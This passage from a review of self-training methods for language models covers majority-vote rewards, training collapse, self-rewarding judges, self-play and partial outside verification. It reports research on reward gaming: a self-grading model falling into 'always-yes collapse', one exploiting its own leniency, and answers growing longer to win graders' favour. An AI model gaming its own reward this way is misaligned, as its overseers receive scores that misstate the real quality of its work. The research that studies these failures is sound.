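For questions with a correct majority, the updates based on true answers had an average pairwise cosine of about 0.022. If each update is scaled to length 1, the sum over 256 questions has length 41, compared with 16 if the updates had no shared direction. The errors caused by wrong votes had almost no shared direction, so they largely cancelled while the useful part kept growing. In the first training batch, 76 questions had a wrong majority answer, but the researchers estimated that the whole vote-based update still made a correct answer more likely on 82% of them.

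Errors that share a direction don't cancel. When Wilson and colleagues flipped 20% of the true rewards at random, the update still pointed in the right direction. When they flipped the same share by a rule based on solution length, the cosine fell to 0.29, and at 31% it was negative. Self-certainty also fell short, with a cosine of 0.90 on one Qwen model. Adjusting for answer length raised this to 0.97, but the adjusted reward reached only 0.76 to 0.79 on the Llama models. Confidence is biased toward a certain kind of answer on every question, so its errors are more likely to add up.

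They then trained Qwen3-4B-Base for 20 steps on either votes or true answers, using the same questions for both. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 of the hardest MATH-500 problems, which weren't in the training set. Training on votes corrected 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would have. On all 500 problems, accuracy on a single attempt rose by 24 points with votes and by 26 with true answers. The accuracy of the majority answer among 64 attempts rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with true answers. Training on votes therefore mainly made the model's answers more consistent, and improved the majority answers only slightly.

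This evidence corrects the theory of a single question. A question's answers change mostly because of what the model learns on other questions, so a real network's final accuracy can exceed the share of questions with a correct initial majority. Wilson and colleagues cite TTRL's result on MATH-500, where Qwen2.5-Math-7B started with a majority-vote accuracy of 66.4% and ended at 85.2%. If a model usually checks its arithmetic on easy questions, and the answers it reaches that way win the vote, it can learn to check its arithmetic on hard questions too, without any outside information.

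The theory still describes what happens when little else influences the model's answers to a question, as in the single-problem runs. It also holds for an error that many questions share, because correct majorities on other questions don't outweigh the wrong votes. Training can still end badly even if each step moves the model in a good direction. Over nine consecutive steps, the errors had an average cosine of 0.03 with one another, which made them accumulate slightly faster than random errors would. Twenty steps are also far fewer than the hundreds after which similar models collapsed, and the vote-trained model's entropy was already rising sharply after step 15.

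### Why more problems can make collapse more likely

If wrong votes tend to cancel, adding more problems should make training safer, whereas He and colleagues found the opposite. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, proposes a mechanism using a simplified model in which N problems each have two possible answers, + and −. The log-odds of the + answer to problem i are

z_i = u_i + λv,

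where u_i is a parameter that affects only that problem, v is one that affects all of them, and λ is the strength of the shared effect. In a language model, v could represent a bias towards short answers or a particular number.

At the start, half the problems lean each way, so their effects on v nearly cancel. Training then makes the model more certain of its answer to each problem, but more slowly as the number of problems N grows, because each problem receives only 1/N of the training. Meanwhile, a small chance imbalance in v shifts some votes, which shift v further, at a speed that doesn't depend on N. With three attempts per problem, a problem stops amplifying the imbalance once the probability of its leading answer passes about 79%. With more problems, they take longer to all reach that point, so the imbalance has more time to grow. If it grows large enough, it overturns the minority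 answers, and the model gives every problem the same answer.

The critical number of problems is roughly

N_c ≈ ln(1/δ) / (λ² × ln[F*/F(a)]),

where δ is the size of the initial imbalance, a is the problems' initial confidence, F(a) is how fast a problem at that confidence becomes more certain, and F* is the highest such speed. Doubling λ reduces the critical number to about a quarter. Lower initial confidence also reduces it, which fits the observation that less certain models collapse sooner.

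In simulations of this model with λ = 0.1 and leading answers that started at 62%, collapse began at about 536 problems. With fewer problems, accuracy stayed near its initial 80%, but with more it fell to 50% while agreement approached 100%. Answers to problems that started above the 79% level never changed, even in runs ten times as long.

Ding also trained a small Transformer to judge whether the first three of six digits add up to more than the last three. A version designed without a shared direction never collapsed until Ding put one back. This is good evidence for the mechanism in that network, but the theory predicted individual outcomes poorly. Its best predictor, based on measurements of the untrained network, was correct in 71% of cases, no better than always predicting collapse. One network with no measured risk of collapse collapsed in 17 of 42 runs.

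Nobody has yet measured λ in a pretrained language model, so the theory can't be used to explain why the threshold for Qwen3-1.7B-Base lay between 128 and 512 problems. The theory does show how collapse could be compatible with the cancelling errors that Wilson and colleagues found. In Ding's model, the pushes from different problems also cancel almost perfectly at first, and the damage comes from a tiny remainder that grows over many steps. The small shared component in Wilson and colleagues' errors might be such a remainder, but their runs were too short to tell.

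### Attempts to prevent collapse

The simplest remedy is to stop training early. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to find when performance peaks, which reintroduces an outside check. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) surveys other safeguards, such as TTRL-Guard, which is designed to intervene before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, these methods reduce the problem but still derive the reward from the model's own answers.

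Balancing the answers doesn't necessarily help either. Ding added a reward for using both answers equally often across all problems. This prevented collapse and preserved accuracy in the simplified model. The Transformer also stopped giving the same answer to every problem, but its answers followed a pattern unrelated to the task, and its accuracy still fell to chance.

Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, study a bonus for rare answers. If a fraction f of the G attempts at a problem give a certain answer, each of them earns an extra −c × ln f. Suppose all but one attempt agree. Those in the majority earn 1 + c × ln[G/(G − 1)], and the exception earns c × ln G. The exception earns more if

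c > 1 / ln(G − 1),

which is 0.514 for eight attempts. Above this value, the bonus should stop the last alternative answers from disappearing.

The effect of the bonus depends on whether it is added before or after GRPO divides each problem's rewards by their standard deviation. When seven of eight attempts agree, the standard deviation is only about 0.33, so the division roughly triples the advantage of the majority answer. It also triples any bonus already added, so a bonus added afterwards has to be about three times larger to have the same effect. For a problem whose answers are still varied, the theory predicts that a bonus added afterwards needs a c of about 1.4.

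The single-problem results also held in a language model. Hwang and Hwang trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for 200 steps on 128 MATH-500 problems, selected so that the most common initial answer was wrong for half of them. Without a bonus, one answer made up at least 95% of the attempts on 66% to 79% of the problems that could still collapse. When the bonus was applied before the division with c = 0.6, this happened on at most 2%. The same bonus applied after the division had almost no effect. The measured thresholds for c were between 0.45 and 0.6 before the division and between 1.2 and 1.8 after it.

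| Correct answers | Untrained | Votes only | Votes and bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 35.4% | 48.1% | 36.5% |
| Best of 32, chosen by a separate reward model | 60.3% | 52.6% | 56.9% |

The bonus raised pass@32 from 56% to 71% compared with votes alone, so the model could still produce a correct answer to many more of the problems. But it removed nearly all of the improvement in single-attempt accuracy. With the reward model choosing among 32 attempts, the untrained model did best, so training on votes had made the model less useful to anyone with a good way of selecting answers. The problems were chosen to be difficult for voting, and the losses may be smaller elsewhere. The bonus can't correct a wrong majority by itself, because it treats all answers alike and, in the theory, never changes their order.

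He and colleagues tried a different internal signal, the model's grades of its own solutions. The task was Countdown, which requires combining given numbers to reach a target. Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base both did better with self-grading than with trajectory-level entropy. The grades became less accurate around step 200, apparently because the model was exploiting its own leniency, but they then recovered, and true performance kept rising. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of two grading prompts, while a version trained to follow instructions worked with both and improved from over 60% to over 80%. Countdown is an unusually favourable case, since solutions are hard to find but can be checked with basic arithmetic.

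### Controls with random rewards

A rise in accuracy after training on votes doesn't prove that the votes caused it. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Rulin Shao and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B rewards unrelated to whether its answers were correct. According to figures that Gupta and Joshi cite, random rewards raised its score by 21.4 points, almost three quarters of the 29.1-point gain from rewarding correct answers.

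*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) offers two possible explanations. The training data of the Qwen2.5-Math models may have overlapped with MATH, so further training might partly bring out remembered solutions. The paper also finds that when the optimiser clips large updates, as is common, random rewards mainly change the model's entropy. This can make a model more consistent even if the rewards contain no information.

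*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) shows that the effect also depends on the prompts. Its experiments gave models strings of random tokens and rewarded their answers by coin toss. The results differed sharply depending on whether an instruction to solve a maths problem came before the tokens. The paper suggests that the instruction elicits useful behaviour, which some of the random updates happen to reinforce. The pattern appeared across model families, in OLMo-2, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B.

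Wrong labels can do surprisingly little harm too. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which Zhu and colleagues used a model's own wrong answers as labels. Even when every label was wrong, the MATH-500 score was only 9 points lower.

These controls weaken the strongest evidence for voting. TTRL's largest gains came from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which is also the only model Shafayat and colleagues used in their main experiments. If random rewards can raise that model's score by 21 points, an improvement from 47% to 83% on MATH-500 can't all be credited to the votes. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same problems for the same number of steps with random rewards, and credit voting only with the gain beyond that.

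Votes probably add some useful signal beyond what random rewards provide. Llama-3.1-8B gained 15 points on MATH-500 with TTRL, and Ministral-8B gained 5, although neither run had a random-reward control. The updates that Wilson and colleagues measured are stronger evidence. On both Qwen and Llama models, updates based on votes pointed in nearly the same direction as updates based on true answers, while updates based on random rewards had no consistent direction.

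### What the experiments leave open

Most of these models have between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and the largest has 32 billion. Zuo and colleagues found that larger models gained more from TTRL, probably because their votes were more accurate. Larger models may also take longer to collapse if they start out more confident, as Ding's theory suggests, but none of the studies followed a large model long enough to find out.

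Nearly all the tasks come from mathematics, where a program can easily compare final answers and wrong answers often differ from one question to the next. Errors are most likely to cancel in this setting. In fields with widespread misconceptions, many questions could share the same error, and voting would then reinforce it. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that no formal framework yet exists for deciding when such votes are reliable.

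The researchers could recognise these collapses because they had the correct answers. Agreement rose while the models were improving and continued to rise while they were getting worse, so someone training a model on questions with no known answers couldn't rely on agreement to detect a collapse.

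## Experiments: models that judge their own work or set their own tasks

Majority voting works only when a program can compare the answers. If a model writes 32 cover letters, all 32 will be different, so no letter gets more than one vote. For open-ended work like this, a loop without an outside check has to rely on the model's own grades, which can help only if the model can tell its better outputs from its worse ones.

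### How much a model gains by grading itself

Song and colleagues measure this ability as the generation-verification gap, the improvement a model can obtain by selecting among its own outputs with its own judgement. For a generator f and a verifier g, they define

gap(f, g) = Q(f filtered by g) − Q(f),

where Q is the average true quality of the outputs. In self-improvement, f and g are the same model. If 50% of a model's answers are right, and 54% of the answers it accepts are right, the gap is 4 percentage points. This is the covariance term of the Price equation under another name, so the gap is positive when the model's grades correlate positively with true quality.

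The researchers used problems with known answers so they could calculate Q, but the models did not see the known answers when grading. Each model wrote 128 answers per problem and graded each answer once. In one method, the grade was the probability the model gave to the word "Correct". In another, the model wrote a short assessment that ended in a verdict or a score out of 10. In a third, it compared answers in pairs, as in a knockout tournament.

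The table shows results for the Qwen-2 models. Gaps are in percentage points, and the GSM8k columns use scores out of 10.

| Parameters | GSM8k accuracy | GSM8k gap | GSM8k relative gap | Natural Questions gap | Sudoku gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 26.2% | 0.6 | 1.6% | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 1.5 billion | 48.8% | 2.8 | 10.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7 billion | 76.4% | 2.0 | 13.7% | 0.8 | −0.1 |
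| 72 billion | 81.7% | 2.1 | 14.3% | 0.3 | 17.0 |

The relative gap is the gain as a share of the possible improvement, averaged over questions. It accounts for the fact that a model with 99% accuracy can gain at most one percentage point, and that its few remaining errors are probably subtle. Song and colleagues found that the relative gap grows roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the computation used for pre-training, while the plain gap shows no such trend.

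The trend is less regular than their summary suggests. With the same grading method, the relative gap was 6.9% for the 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model but 5.5% for the 7-billion one, and it disappeared in Qwen models trained to follow instructions. The researchers' conclusion that small models can't improve themselves also depends on the grading method, since the smallest Qwen-2 model gained as much as 4.6 points on GSM8k when it graded by the probability of "Correct". But that method was the less stable one, and it made the 14-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 model's selection up to 5.6 points worse than no selection.

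Different methods catch different errors. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2 model gained 5.3 points with one method and 2.8 with another, but 7.7 when it kept only answers that passed both.

The gap was close to zero or negative on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. No model gained even one point, although the best answered more than 40% of them correctly. If a model never learned a fact, it usually can't recognise the fact either. But the researchers graded answers only by the probability of "Correct", so a better grading method might have shown a small gap.

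The Sudoku result is more surprising. On 4×4 puzzles, only a few of the largest models improved substantially, even though checking a completed grid is much easier than filling one in. Filtering raised the accuracy of the largest Qwen-2 model from 9% to 26%, while most others stayed near zero. A task that is easy to check in principle can therefore still be too hard for a particular model to check. Song and colleagues suspect that the pre-training data contained plenty of checked mathematics but few checked Sudoku grids.

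### What repeated grading does

The researchers then ran the full loop on GSM8k with four Qwen-1.5 models, which graded their answers with written verdicts. The gap fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for the 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models. On the harder MATH problems, this took about four rounds. When the 7-billion-parameter model instead graded answers by the probability it assigned to the word "Correct", the gap nearly disappeared after one round.

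Scores after retraining would have overstated the effect of the grading. In the first round, the two smaller models improved more than the filter could account for, because they had also learned to write their answers in the format the test required.

Pass@k rose over the rounds for small k but fell for large k, so the models were losing rare correct answers. To find out why, the researchers repeated the loop with the 7-billion-parameter model and a fixed verifier, either an answer key or the 72-billion-parameter model. Pass@k fell only with the model as verifier, and they attribute the drop to wrong answers that it accepted. The answer key's success may not hold for other training methods, since Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning had lower pass@k than the original models at large k.

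### Self-rewarding language models

The best-known attempt to use a model's grades for open-ended work is *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), by Yuan, Pang and colleagues at Meta and New York University. They first fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written examples of requests and answers. They also trained it to grade answers, using 1,630 written assessments whose scores ranked answers in the same order as people had.

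Each round then had four steps:

1. A separate, fixed model wrote new requests.
2. The model in training wrote four answers to each request.
3. It scored each answer out of 5 for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It did this three times, and the researchers averaged the scores.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers formed a pair, and the model trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one.

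The first of these rounds used 3,964 pairs and the second used 6,942. Adding only the best answers to the training data, as a simple filter loop would, did not help.

GPT-4 rated the second model's answer better than the first's on 55.5% of 256 test requests and worse on 11.7%, with ties on the rest. The third model beat the second by 47.7% to 12.5%. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a public leaderboard, GPT-4 rated the first model's answers better than GPT-4 Turbo's 9.9% of the time, the second's 15.4% and the third's 20.4%. The model also seemed to get better at judging. Its ranking of two answers matched the human ranking 78.7% of the time at first and 81.7% at the end.

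But the model's answers also became 2.3 times as long. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that graders tend to rate longer answers more highly, so some of the improvement may be only in length. In a blind human comparison, later models beat the baseline by wider margins, as they did when GPT-4 was the judge. However, the authors did the judging themselves, and the comparison covered only 50 requests.

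Tests with fixed answers showed no such improvement. Between the first and third models, accuracy fell from 60.3% to 57.7% on GSM8k, from 35.5% to 31.9% on Natural Questions and from 57.5% to 53.1% on a set of science questions. It stayed at 69% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. The researchers say performance was mostly maintained and note that the training requests had little to do with these tests. Even so, the results suggest that the model learned to write answers that graders prefer without gaining knowledge or reasoning better. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) likewise describes existing self-rewarding methods as poor at mathematics, and has the model judge individual steps instead.

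The loop also used human examples at the start and another company's model, Claude 2, to compare checkpoints and decide when to stop training. Outside judgement may therefore explain some of the results.

In a later test, the model's judging did not keep improving steadily. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) repeated self-rewarding training for four rounds with a control on answer length. The judge's agreement with people went from 63.0% to 64.1%, then 60.2% and 61.5%. With the paper's own method, in which the model also judges its own judgements, agreement reached 66.6% in the second round but fell to 63.0% by the fourth.

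### Generous judges and self-preference

Every model that Song and colleagues checked gave its own answers 10 out of 10 more often than any other score. Song and colleagues call this self-bias, but the models graded only their own work, so they might have scored other models' answers just as generously. In the strict sense, self-preference means that a judge rates its own output above equally good output from elsewhere. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites studies that find this bias in model judges, along with a preference for long answers and sensitivity to the order of the options.

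Self-preference matters less in a self-grading loop that ranks answers than in one that uses a fixed pass mark. If a model gives all its own answers an extra point, their ranking doesn't change, and DPO pairs depend only on the ranking. With a fixed pass mark, the extra point lets more bad answers through.

The bias does affect the ranking if it is larger for some answers than for others. Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026) argue in *Soft-SVeRL* that a model may be most overconfident about the answers it produces most easily. Self-grading would then act much like a confidence reward and sharpen the model toward its typical output.

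Self-preference can also distort the final evaluation. When GPT-4 compares a new model's answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, a bias toward its own family would make the new model look worse. But this bias would probably affect all rounds similarly, so it is unlikely to explain why Yuan and colleagues' scores rose. The increase in answer length is more likely to have inflated the scores.

### When the judge changes along with the model

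Zhu and colleagues tested self-rewarding training on newer, smaller models, with GPT-5 as the outside grader. On a safety task, three of the four models improved or held steady over three rounds, with Qwen-2.5-7B rising from 86.6% to 90.1%. The fourth, Llama-3.2-3B, fell from 88.6% to 45.4%, and the agreement between its grades and GPT-5's fell from 71.8% to 44.4%. These results still depend on how a model grades safety, but GPT-5 did not change during training and was not used to select the answers.

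The researchers changed some of Llama-3.1-8B's grades to find out how accurate self-grading needs to be. When they left the grades alone, 84.8% initially matched GPT-5's, and the model's answers improved by 2.3 points over three rounds. At 80.6% agreement the improvement was only 0.3 points, and at 72.1% the model lost 13.3 points. At 17% it collapsed, with only 11.6% of its answers still acceptable. The threshold differed between models, so these percentages aren't a general rule.

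Agreement is also a weak measure when most answers are good. GPT-5 accepted about 90% of Llama-3.1-8B's answers at the start. If grades are pass or fail, a judge that passed everything would have agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time, more often than the model did. Such a judge would be useless for selection, and its Youden's index would be zero.

The most informative experiment compared a judge that changed along with the model to a frozen copy. Both runs began with the same update, which was based on corrupted grades. When initial agreement was 72.1%, quality then fell another 12.8 points with the changing judge but only 0.1 with the frozen one. When initial agreement was 17%, it fell another 48.8 points with the changing judge and 6.0 with the frozen one. The corrupted grades did some damage directly, but most of the later damage came from the judge getting worse as the model trained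 on its verdicts.

### The always-yes failure

Dash and colleagues found a more direct version of this problem in reinforcement learning. They split each request into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements, such as "exactly three bullet points". The model's reward depended on how many requirements the grader marked as met. To measure how well the model actually met such requirements, they used IFEval, a benchmark of 541 requests with requirements that a program can check.

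When Cohere's Command R7B graded its own answers this way, its IFEval score fell from 73.9% to 55.1% over 400 steps. The researchers call this failure "always-yes collapse". The model approves nearly every item whether or not the answer satisfies it, and the measured reward rises while the answers get worse.

This can happen because the average reward depends on two things that the same parameters control:

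average reward = Σ p(y) × s(y),

where p(y) is the probability that the model writes answer y, and s(y) is the score it gives that answer. A separate judge fixes s, so training can raise the average only by making high-scoring answers more probable. If the model is its own judge, training can also raise s for the answers it already writes.

Suppose that 60% of a model's answers are good, and that it approves 90% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Its average reward is 0.66. Nothing in the reward itself favours improving the answers over approving more of them. Raising the share of good answers to 70% would increase the reward to 0.72, but approving everything would increase it to 1 without improving any answers.

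Once the judge approves everything, all attempts get the same reward and training should stall, so indiscriminate approval doesn't fully explain a 19-point loss. The damage may have occurred earlier, while the judge still approved some bad answers more readily than good ones. Alternatively, the parameter changes that led the model to approve everything may also have affected how it wrote.

Yuan and colleagues' method doesn't reward leniency so directly, because the grades are fixed before each round of training begins. But the judge can still change as a side effect. Zhu and colleagues show that a small update with learning rate η changes the model's judging loss by about

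−η⟨g, h⟩,

where g is the gradient used to train the answers and h is the gradient of the judging loss. If the two point in broadly the same direction, learning to answer better also makes the model a better judge, as Yuan and colleagues observed. If bad grades turn g against h, the judge gets worse and will probably produce more bad grades in the next round. The proof covers only a single step, so it doesn't show that the decline must continue.

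### What stabilised self-grading

Dash and colleagues combined several remedies. The model graded each item up to eight times to reduce noise. It also trained as a judge on examples with known correct verdicts and on those of its own recent answers where its repeated verdicts agreed often enough. A penalty discouraged yes votes on certain items when the answer as a whole had failed.

With labelled examples and the penalty, the IFEval score reached 75.6%. Adding the model's recent answers raised it to 76.3%, and increasing the number of votes from three to eight raised it to 77.0%. The table compares this with other graders.

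| Grader during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| The model itself, with all safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| Frozen copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 200 | 82.4% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 200 | 84.0% |
| Program that checks the rules | 200 | 87.2% |

The safeguards turned a large loss into a gain of about 3 points, but the stabilised run was only a quarter as long and may have stopped before problems appeared. The labelled examples also provide an outside check on the judge, so the result is weak evidence of what a closed loop can do.

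Using a frozen copy of the model as the judge avoided collapse but produced no improvement, even though a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1, had written the checklists. When OpenAI's GPT-OSS models, which are separate from the model in training, judged with the same checklists, the score rose by 8 to 10 points. Freezing the judge can therefore prevent a feedback loop without giving the model anything useful to learn from.

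Checklists made grading more accurate. GPT-OSS-20B's Youden's index was 0.14 when it judged whole answers and 0.59 when it judged one requirement at a time. After 500 steps, checklist training scored 84.2% and whole-answer training 80.8%. With the larger GPT-OSS-120B, checklists raised the index from 0.26 to 0.57, but whole-answer training scored slightly higher. This fits Rad and colleagues' analysis, in which any positive index is enough for progress and a higher one mainly makes it faster. Dash and colleagues also suggest that the index understates the whole-answer judge's accuracy, because the judge may reject an answer for a factual error that the rule-checking program doesn't check for.

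### Models that set their own questions

A self-training loop can also generate its own tasks. This is usually called self-play, after the method game-playing programs use to improve by competing against themselves. The rules of a game determine who won, but a question invented by a model has no built-in way to check the answer.

In R-Zero (2025), a model writes both the questions and the answers it trains on. One copy, the challenger, sets tasks for another, the solver. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* (2025) classifies R-Zero as ungrounded self-play, in contrast to methods that run code to check answers. The method in that paper keeps R-Zero's loop but shows the challenger a few human-written examples, then selects questions of medium difficulty from both the synthetic and the human-written questions.

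Training answers are hard to keep accurate in an ungrounded loop. As the solver improves, the questions must get harder to remain useful, but a model's own answers are least reliable on the questions it finds hardest. The share of correct training answers could therefore fall from round to round even as the solver improves.

Liu, Jin and colleagues (2025) tried to solve this in *SPICE* by tying each question to a document. The challenger reads a passage from a collection of 20,000 documents and writes a question whose answer is in the passage. The same model then tries to answer the question eight times without seeing the passage. It gets a reward of 1 for each answer that matches the one from the document and 0 otherwise.

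The challenger earns the most when half of the attempts succeed. If v is the variance of the eight results, its reward for a valid question is

exp[−(v − 0.25)² / 0.02].

That gives 1 for four correct attempts, 0.37 for seven and 0.04 for eight. A question with no correct attempts also gets 0.04, which discourages questions whose recorded answer is plainly wrong. But an ambiguous question with two defensible answers could get the maximum.

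After 640 steps of SPICE training, the average score on mathematics and general reasoning benchmarks rose from 35.8% to 44.9% for Qwen3-4B-Base and from 43.0% to 48.7% for Qwen3-8B-Base. Two models from another family, OctoThinker, gained 10.5 and 11.9 points. These tests have known answers, so the gains can't come merely from learning to score well with a judge. Liu and colleagues also ran R-Zero, using its public code and the same evaluation procedure, and SPICE beat it on all four models.

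Both roles improved during training. A solver from step 200 answered 55% of the questions set by the challenger from the same step, but only 35% of those set by later challengers. Later solvers answered 85% of the step-200 challenger's questions. Training only the solver gave slower progress, because the questions didn't get harder as the solver improved.

### Whether the documents make the difference

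Liu and colleagues give two reasons why self-play without documents should stop improving a model. Errors in invented questions and answers accumulate as the model trains on them. The challenger and solver also have the same knowledge, so it is difficult for the challenger to produce questions that are hard for the solver, and the questions tend to become simpler and more repetitive. Documents give the challenger information that the solver lacks, and a large collection keeps supplying new subjects.

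They tested this by removing the documents while keeping the rest of the method. The model improved less, and the challenger failed to keep the questions difficult enough for sustained learning. This supports their claim that the documents matter, but it doesn't show which of the documents' effects is responsible. Removing them takes away the source of correct answers, the variety of subjects and the difference in knowledge together. It also removes a lot of new text, much of it mathematical, that the model could learn from indirectly. Training the same model on the same documents in the ordinary way would show how much of the improvement depends on self-play.

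The documents are also a weaker check than an answer key. The challenger extracts each recorded answer itself, and the validity test checks only the question's format. If the challenger misreads a passage, the solver can earn a reward for repeating the mistake. Access to the passage makes such errors less likely, but the reward calculation does not recheck the recorded answer against it.

Liu and colleagues go further and claim that models without external grounding "inevitably plateau or collapse". *MM-Zero* (2026), which applies self-play to models that interpret images and uses no external training data, reports continued improvement over five rounds. One of its models, Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct, went from 50.7% to 54.1% on visual mathematics in the first three rounds. Average accuracy was still rising in the fifth, when it reached 56.6%. Another model, Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, graded the answers.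 Five rounds are too few to rule out a later plateau, but they are more than the two or three after which Song and colleagues' models stopped gaining on GSM8k. A loop that keeps producing new tasks may therefore keep improving models for longer than one that grades answers to the same questions.

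## Experiments: training with outside checks

A model trained with an outside check can still learn the wrong thing, but only where the check is wrong or incomplete. Researchers first checked models' answers against known answers, and later used programs and proof checkers that can also judge answers to new problems.

### From answer keys to proof checkers

An early example is STaR, which Zelikman and colleagues published in 2022. Their 6-billion-parameter model wrote out its reasoning for each training question. They kept the reasoning that ended in the known answer, fine-tuned the model on it and repeated the cycle. When the model got a question wrong, they gave it the answer as a hint and asked for reasoning that led to that answer. On common-sense questions, the trained model nearly matched a fine-tuned GPT-3, which is about 30 times larger.

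Hints let a model train on questions it can't yet solve, but the reasoning it writes to fit a known answer may not be valid. Singh and colleagues left hints out of ReST-EM, the method behind their PaLM 2 experiment, because in early trials hints had led to more solutions with right answers but wrong reasoning. They drew many samples per question instead.

Both methods need questions with known answers, but in *Absolute Zero* (2025), the model writes its own questions in the form of short Python programs. It then predicts a program's output, finds an input that gives a certain output, or writes a program that fits some examples. A Python interpreter runs the code to check the tasks and the answers. With this training, a 7-billion-parameter coding model gained about 10 points on average across programming and mathematics tests.

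The paper lists its training data as "no data", while one comparable system used 457,000 mathematics problems and 27,000 programming problems. This refers only to the training tasks, since the model had already learned from a great deal of human code and text. Still, the answers are more reliable than in self-play based on documents, where the model can misread a passage, because the interpreter determines what a program outputs.

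Google DeepMind's AlphaProof uses Lean, a programming language for mathematics in which a small program checks every step of a proof. A language model translated ordinary mathematics problems into millions of Lean statements. AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove each one, then trained on the proofs that Lean accepted. It solved three of the six problems at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, although people translated those problems into Lean by hand and some solutions took days.

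Translation errors matter less in training than in a competition. A mistranslated problem is still a usable exercise, because a proof that Lean accepts is correct for the statement as written, even if it doesn't answer the original question.

### Checking only some of the answers

Known answers are hard to get, so several groups have studied how little outside checking is enough. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Liao, Röhrich and colleagues, 2026) added a weak check to TTRL, which trains a model on its own majority votes. A small language model turned each solution into a Python program, ran it and compared the output with the solution's answer. In the best setting, a solution that passed counted as five votes instead of one.

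This method beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of five models and three mathematics tests. The average gain per model was only 1.5 to 2.9 points, and several individual gains were smaller than the variation between runs, so the consistency of the gains is more convincing than their size.

Gupta and Joshi report that only 25 to 39% of the solutions that passed this check were right. The check could still help because most solutions were wrong to begin with. Suppose one solution in five is right, and the check passes half of the right ones and a fifth of the wrong ones. Then 38% of the solutions that pass are right, nearly twice the original share. If a solution gets five votes for passing and one for failing, right solutions average 3 votes and wrong ones 1.8.

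Counting only solutions that pass would favour right answers even more strongly in this example, but it would discard about three quarters of the votes. A few wrongly accepted solutions could then decide the result. In the experiments, this strict version was less reliable than giving passing solutions extra votes.

The gain was much larger on logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. The model solved 52.1% of them before training, 48.6% after training on plain majority votes, and 78.5% after training with a logic solver checking the solutions. The improvement depended on using the tool to check answers. Performance fell when Liao and colleagues let the model use the Python interpreter while solving mathematics problems but still rewarded the majority answer.

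In *JURY-RL*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) used Lean to check only the majority answer to each problem. If the proof succeeded, every attempt with that answer earned a reward. If it failed, a fallback reward favoured the more common of the remaining answers. They trained three models on 7,500 MATH problems. The table gives average scores on nine tests of mathematics, programming and general ability.

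| Training reward | Qwen3-1.7B-Base | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.0% | 28.0% | 29.5% |
| Majority vote | 32.6% | 30.9% | 41.4% |
| Lean check, nothing if the proof fails | 33.5% | 30.6% | 43.2% |
| Lean check with the fallback reward | 35.4% | 31.9% | 43.9% |
| True answers | 35.6% | 31.5% | 43.9% |

On two of the three models, the fallback contributed at least as much as the proof check. The researchers describe it as a penalty on the majority answer when that answer is unproved, but their formula makes the penalty tiny. If four of eight attempts give the unproved majority answer, three give a second answer and one gives a third, their rewards are about −0.003, 0.09 and −0.25 respectively. The fallback mainly rewards the second most common answer and penalizes rarer ones.

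Another result casts doubt on how closely the method matched true answers. The researchers also tried rewarding the majority answer when its proof failed. By their formula, this is the same as plain voting, because the majority answer gets a reward of 1 whether or not its proof succeeds. Yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.2% with this reward and 41.4% with plain voting. The researchers attribute the drop to false consensus, but if the two rewards were identical, it must come from chance or some other difference in the setup. In that case, differences of a few tenths of a point between the Lean method and true answers mean very little. The evidence that the Lean method beats voting is also weaker than the table suggests.

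### Choosing which answers to check

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (May 2026) tested CARE, a method that obtains true answers for only 20% of training problems. They trained Qwen3 base models on about 17,000 competition problems and tested them on six other sets of mathematics problems.

| Problems with true answers | 1.7B model | 4B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, votes only | 23.2% | 32.0% | 36.5% |
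| 20%, chosen at random | 22.9% | 32.2% | 35.5% |
| 20%, chosen with knowledge of all the answers | 22.8% | 35.0% | 39.5% |
| 20%, chosen by CARE | 25.7% | 37.1% | 43.6% |
| All | 26.7% | 41.1% | 44.6% |

With a fifth of the answers, CARE closed between 55% and 88% of the gap between voting and full labels. The choice of problems depends on how much a true answer would change the training update. The researchers measure this by

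s = ‖A − Ã‖,

the distance between the list of GRPO's relative scores computed from the true answer, A, and the list computed from the vote, Ã. Suppose four of eight attempts give the same wrong answer. If three others are right, s is about 5.3. If none is right, it is only 2.8. A true answer is therefore most valuable when the right answer is a close runner-up. If no attempt is right, the true answer can cancel a bad update but gives the model nothing to reinforce.

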